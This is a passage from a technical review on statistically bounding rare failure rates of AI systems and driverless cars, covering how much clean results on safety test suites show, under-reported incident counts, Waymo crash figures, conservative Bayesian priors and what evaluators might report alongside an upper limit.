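Kaur also audited eight widely used test suites, starting from how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind between two failure rates, $p$ and half of $p$. After $n$ clean, independent prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about $e^{np/2}$. Below a certain $p$, the result barely matters. Kaur's formula gives these cutoffs:

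| Clean prompts | Odds do not even halve if $p$ is below | Odds fall less than tenfold if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 520 (AdvBench) | 1 in 375 | 1 in 113 |
| 2,100 (largest suite) | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 456 |
| 100,000 (assumed practical maximum) | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 21,700 |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to give a system with a 1% failure rate less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None has the roughly 3,000 needed to do the same for a failure rate of 0.1%.

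Comparing two systems is harder. When one system fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the suites had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per system. If the worse system failed on 8% of prompts, half of the suites would be large enough.

In the audit, Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates. One suite, XSTest, measures whether models refuse safe requests, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, so their clean results would mean different things.

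Kaur argues that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true when 520 prompts are used to compare a failure rate of $p=1\%$ with half that rate, but both results favour the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five failures and the lower one about 2.6. For rare harms, a clean result still favours the lower rate, but a single failure favours the higher one and is much stronger evidence. At $p=0.01\%$, a clean test of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the higher rate by under 3%, while a single failure almost doubles them.

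### Incident reports without a denominator

Once a system is in use, evaluators can also count reported incidents. If people use the system $E$ times and a share $\rho$ of failures reaches a database, the expected number of reports is

$$\rho\,E\,\theta.$$

The reports determine only the product of the failure rate and the probability that a failure gets reported. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) notes that complete reporting with a correspondingly lower failure rate always fits the counts just as well. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) suggests separating the two by using either an informative prior or some data known to be complete. Suppose a database has 10 reports from 10 million uses. With a flat prior, the 95% upper limit is 1.7 failures per million uses if every failure gets reported, and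 170 per million if 1% do. Collecting more reports would not reduce this hundredfold difference.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, says that none of its counts estimates how often failures happen, because it samples what people publish. To test how misleading published reports can be, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared driverless-car incidents in a database built from media reports with the collision reports that California requires by law. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and no more than 0.20 after allowing for reporting delays. When the researchers classified each month by its apparent level of risk, the two sources agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

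Some of the data on driverless cars include miles driven, which is unusual. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment the reduction would be about 74%, so under-reporting affects the size of the reduction, but Waymo's rate is lower either way.

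The most severe crashes are rare enough for the zero-failure formula to apply in single cities. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in three of them, and lists each as a 100% reduction. With a flat prior, the 95% upper limits per million miles are:

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo upper limit | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
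| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Atlanta data do not yet rule out a rate above the human rate. The published figures for all five cities together imply three such crashes, which gives an upper limit of 0.03, compared with a human rate of 0.21.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The choice of what to count mattered a great deal, because the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, classed only 22% of all reported crashes of highly automated vehicles as possibly or definitely of that kind. Other operators can't be compared this way because most do not disclose their miles, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show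 lower crash rates* (2026) reports.

### Ranking risks from incident counts

OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks language-model risks largely by expert vote. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of risk, and hand-checked a sample. The share of correct labels ranged from 13% in the worst categories to 93% in the best. To correct for these errors, Lambros and Wilson included them in a Bayesian model of the incident counts, which they fitted by MCMC.

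Most categories had intervals that spanned ten or more places in the ranking. Experts ranked prompt injection (an attacker hiding instructions in text that a model reads) first, but it came twelfth in the incident data, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th. Agreement between the experts and the incident data was 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

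Some of that width comes from priors that stand in for missing measurements. For one of the two kinds of incident, 16 of the 20 categories had no measurement of the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Lambros and Wilson gave that share a prior with a mean of about 1% and a 90% interval from 0.05% to 2.9%, so the correction could multiply a count by anything from 34 to about 2,000. The intervals don't account for exposure or reporting, because the model estimates how many incidents of each kind the databases contain. That number may differ greatly from how often a system fails in that way.

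### The worst prior that fits stated beliefs

Corrections like these depend on priors, and the upper limit does too when failures are few. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that a complete prior then adds assumptions nobody holds, which can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions. An engineer may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", but not the shape of a full prior distribution.

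Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other researchers in software reliability, needs only such partial statements. It uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that agree with the statements.

Suppose the evaluator has confidence $\gamma$ that the failure rate is at most $\theta_0$, and wants a 95% upper limit $u$ after $n$ clean trials. The worst prior puts probability $\gamma$ exactly at $\theta_0$, the acceptable rate that a clean test supports least. It puts the rest just above $u$, the unacceptable rate that a clean test contradicts least. The posterior odds that the rate is below $u$ are then

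$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;e^{\,n(u-\theta_0)}.$$

Setting these odds to 19, which corresponds to 95%, gives

$$u=\theta_0+\frac1n\ln\frac{19(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

for any $\gamma$ below 95%. With $\theta_0$ at one in 10,000, the limits in failures per million trials are:

| Prior belief | 1,000 clean trials | 100,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 3,000 | 30 |
| 50% confident | 3,040 | 129 |
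| 80% confident | 1,660 | 116 |
| 90% confident | 850 | 107 |

After 1,000 trials, an evaluator with good grounds for confidence gets a limit below the one from the flat prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that prior confidence could in this way reduce the test driving needed for autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. But after 100,000 trials, the conservative limit is about four times the flat-prior one. It cannot fall below $\theta_0$, because the evaluator has not specified how far below $\theta_0$ the rate might be. A limit below $\theta_0$ requires a further belief, for example about the chance that the system has no fault at all.

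The method is conservative only for the quantity its prior was chosen for. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the worst prior for an upper limit is not the worst prior for the average failure rate, and that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic.

Errors in the likelihood also carry over into the method's results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to trials whose outcomes may depend on the previous trial's outcome. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers records that lack detail. In its example, a driverless car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A less detailed log would record only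 that there were four failures. The paper finds that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can be dangerously optimistic.

### What to report beside the limit

Kaur reviewed nine public reports from AI developers and found only one measurement of a harm rate with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. None gave the correlation between trials. Drawing partly on Kaur's reporting template, an evaluator should state:

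- the number of failures and the number of trials, as whole numbers;
- the unit of a trial (a prompt, a response, a campaign or a mile), and how many trials share a template or prompt;
- the judge's two error rates, and the number of human labels behind each;
- how the test prompts differ from real use, and for incident data, the number of uses and the assumed reporting probability;
- the prior, and whether the limit is one-sided;
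- how the posterior was computed, including the divergence, the family and the scale of any approximation;
- the results of the checks, such as Pareto k-hat, the number of draws above the limit, and fits from other starting points.

The last item is a table that shows how the limit changes with each assumption. For 1,000 clean prompts from 40 templates, it might look like this:

| Assumption | 95% upper limit per 1,000 |
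|---|---|
| Flat prior, independent prompts, perfect judge | 3.0 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.9 |
| Normal fit to the log rate, reverse KL | 3.1 |
| Normal fit to the log rate, forward KL | 4.6 |
| Judge catches 90% of failures | 3.3 |
| Judge catches 20% of failures | 15 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within templates | 6.1 |
| Correlation of 0.3 within templates | 12 |
| Some kinds of prompt twice as common in use | 6.0 |
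| Correlation of 0.1, 90% judge and twice as common | 13 |

In this example, changing the divergence raises the limit by at most about half, while a poor judge or strongly clustered prompts can raise it four- or fivefold.
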